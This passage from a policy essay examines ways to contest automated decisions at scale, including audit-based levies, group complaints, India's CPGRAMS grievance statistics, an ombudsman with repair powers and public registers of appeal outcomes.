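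Rising fees would also reward a company for hiding its appeals page. A levy based on the error rate found by an independent audit would remove that motive, because the company can't lower the audited rate by discouraging complaints. With a sample of 2,000, the levy could be 25% too high or too low, and a company would contest it. A sample of 20,000 would cut the uncertainty to about 8%. It would take 20,000 hours of work, which is still fewer than the lender spends hearing appeals.

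### Complaints by groups

A single complaint on behalf of everyone paid weekly could serve the same purpose as the audit. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) describes a "homogenizing effect" that should make such cases easier to bring. When one automated system replaces many human decision-makers, a court is more likely to find a common point of failure, whereas loan officers misreading payslips would each have made different mistakes. The article also describes an opposing effect, since AI lets companies treat each customer differently. A lender whose system weighed different facts for each applicant could argue that no two refusals had the same cause.

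The Australian class action over Robodebt fits the first description because one faulty calculation produced the debts, but it came only after years of separate challenges.

A group challenge needs someone to organise it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of more than 40 disputes over AI systems, finds that the people affected usually start the challenge themselves when the harm is tangible and falls on identifiable individuals. When the harm is diffuse or hard to attribute to any one case, public-interest groups act on behalf of the people exposed to it. These groups often object to the practices behind the decisions, such as weak human oversight or secrecy about the use of AI, which a reviewer of a single refusal can't change.

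Europe's dispute settlement bodies have shown that this works on a small scale, for instance when digiQ's cases exposed gaps in the platforms' Slovak filters. But the bodies decided the cases post by post and had no power to order a better Slovak filter. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further, calling for laws that treat affected groups as holders of rights and considering several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. In the lender's case, such a right would be most useful if it came with data. A women's organisation that could demand the approval rates of equally qualified men and women could detect a bias that no single applicant can see.

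Group complaints are also distorted, because organisers choose the cases that suit their cause. A group such as people who have changed their surnames may have no organisation to represent it.

### Closing 216,827 complaints in a month

India's general portal for complaints about public services shows what can go wrong when an institution handles many complaints. The portal belongs to the Department of Administrative Reforms and Public Grievances (DARPG). In its July report, DARPG (2026) counted about 221,000 complaints received by central ministries and departments that month and 216,827 redressed. The average complaint took 13 days in 2026, according to Tech Observer's *CPGRAMS data* (2026), an article on the department's April report. The system's volume and speed are impressive.

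In April the department began to study recurring complaints. Tech Observer reports that ten categories produced more than 501,000 complaints between 2022 and 2025. The largest category, with 152,102, came from farmers whose payments under PM-KISAN, an income support scheme, had stopped after a few instalments. Land records were incomplete or not linked to the scheme's database, and local offices did not respond. Closing a complaint did not restart the payments, so the same farmers filed again. Another 67,776 complaints concerned income tax, and officials had marked some of these as disposed of before the refund reached the taxpayer.

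The July report adds ten categories and 144,334 complaints. For each category, the analysts read a random sample of about 50 files. A sample that size can reveal a common failing but is not precise enough to measure how common it is, since a share near one half could be off by 14 points either way. In airline cases, they found refunds that the airline's records showed as processed but passengers had never received, and complaints were closed without anyone checking. Customers of the postal payments bank had their whole accounts frozen over a report of fraud, with no date for a review, much like people suspended by a platform.

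The online feedback people left afterwards fits this picture. In July the 44 busiest departments received about 29,000 responses, and only 19% expressed satisfaction. The true share of satisfied people is probably higher, since unhappy people are more likely to leave feedback and the department left out its telephone survey that month because it was changing call centres.

The way the government scores its departments may be part of the explanation. In the monthly index, speed and backlog make up about 38% of a department's score, satisfied feedback makes up 15%, and having few appeals makes up another 15%. The index does not record whether refunds arrive, and a department can improve its appeals score either by solving problems or by making appeals seem pointless.

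India's government reports how many appeals its committees for platform disputes have "disposed of", a figure that could also be mistaken for the number of people who got redress. Similarly, the lender could answer all 24,500 appeals within a day without correcting a single decision. To measure redress, a regulator would have to count the loans granted after appeal, and could telephone a few hundred randomly chosen appellants to ask what they had received.

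### An ombudsman who can order repairs

DARPG's analysts found causes but only offer them to departments for consideration. Senior officials with authority over whole departments also hold review meetings, but these have dealt mostly with individual cases. The 398 meetings held between February 2025 and July 2026 resolved 1,878 cases and took up 63 systemic policy issues, roughly one for every six meetings.

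An ombudsman with the power to order repairs would be the most direct way to reach the 120,000 people represented by the audit's 60 errors. The office would draw its own samples, since a company could choose files that make it look good. It would also need access to the software's records and the power to make the company reopen every similar case by a deadline. No body reviewed here has had all of these powers. Australia's ombudsman left the legality of Robodebt unsettled, and the scheme ran for two more years. The Oversight Board has come closest to making a company repair a process, with Meta's image banks after the Colombian cartoon case. But Meta was free to refuse, and it has declined or sidestepped almost a quarter of the Board's recommendations.

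Giving one office this much power makes its capture more damaging. A lender that won over the ombudsman could keep all 300,000 errors from being corrected, while winning over one dispute settlement reviewer would affect only a few cases. Klonick's worry about government control also applies fully to speech. An Indian ombudsman with power over platforms' filters, appointed the same way as the committees' members, could order platforms to remove more criticism of the government. The danger is smaller for loans and benefits, though Robodebt was the government's own scheme, so an official would have had to order the government to stop it.

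Individual appeals offer some protection against a misleading error rate. If the ombudsman reports a rate of 1% but tribunals keep reversing refusals for the same reason, journalists and lawyers have grounds to question that figure, but they can do so only if they can read the results.

### Published reasons

Robodebt showed the harm done by unpublished rulings. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules that changed as a result. It would also require reviewers to respond to substantial points and institutions to review recurring issues regularly. Its test of a good appeal is whether it provides "a credible second look", and for that the reviewer may need material about the model as well as the individual file.

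Griffin and Stallman doubt that published decisions can work as precedents on platforms, where the rules change constantly and posts vary widely. The same may be true of a lender that retrains its model every month. But a register can be useful without creating precedents. Few people would read 24,500 reasoned decisions about loans. From a table showing 2,400 reversals because of misread weekly wages, an applicant could learn what to check and a regulator what to order. Publishing the counts would also let outsiders see whether a type of error disappears after the company says it has fixed the problem. For this to work, reviewers would have to keep their categories stable. In India, complaints about housing loans fell from 4,071 to 821 in a year, partly because the department had moved some of them to another category.

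The reasons given for a decision also need to refer to a rule, and many AI products barely have one. Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of the Oversight Board, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that people should be able to object to a chatbot's false or harmful answer, receive a reply, and reach a person in severe cases. They note that Meta's published policy for its AI ran to just over three pages, compared with roughly 80 pages of standards for its social networks. A lender's reviewer can check a refusal against the lending criteria, but a reviewer at an AI company whose chatbot has called a man a murderer may have no written rule on how quickly the company must act, or on what it must do if the chatbot repeats the claim in other words.
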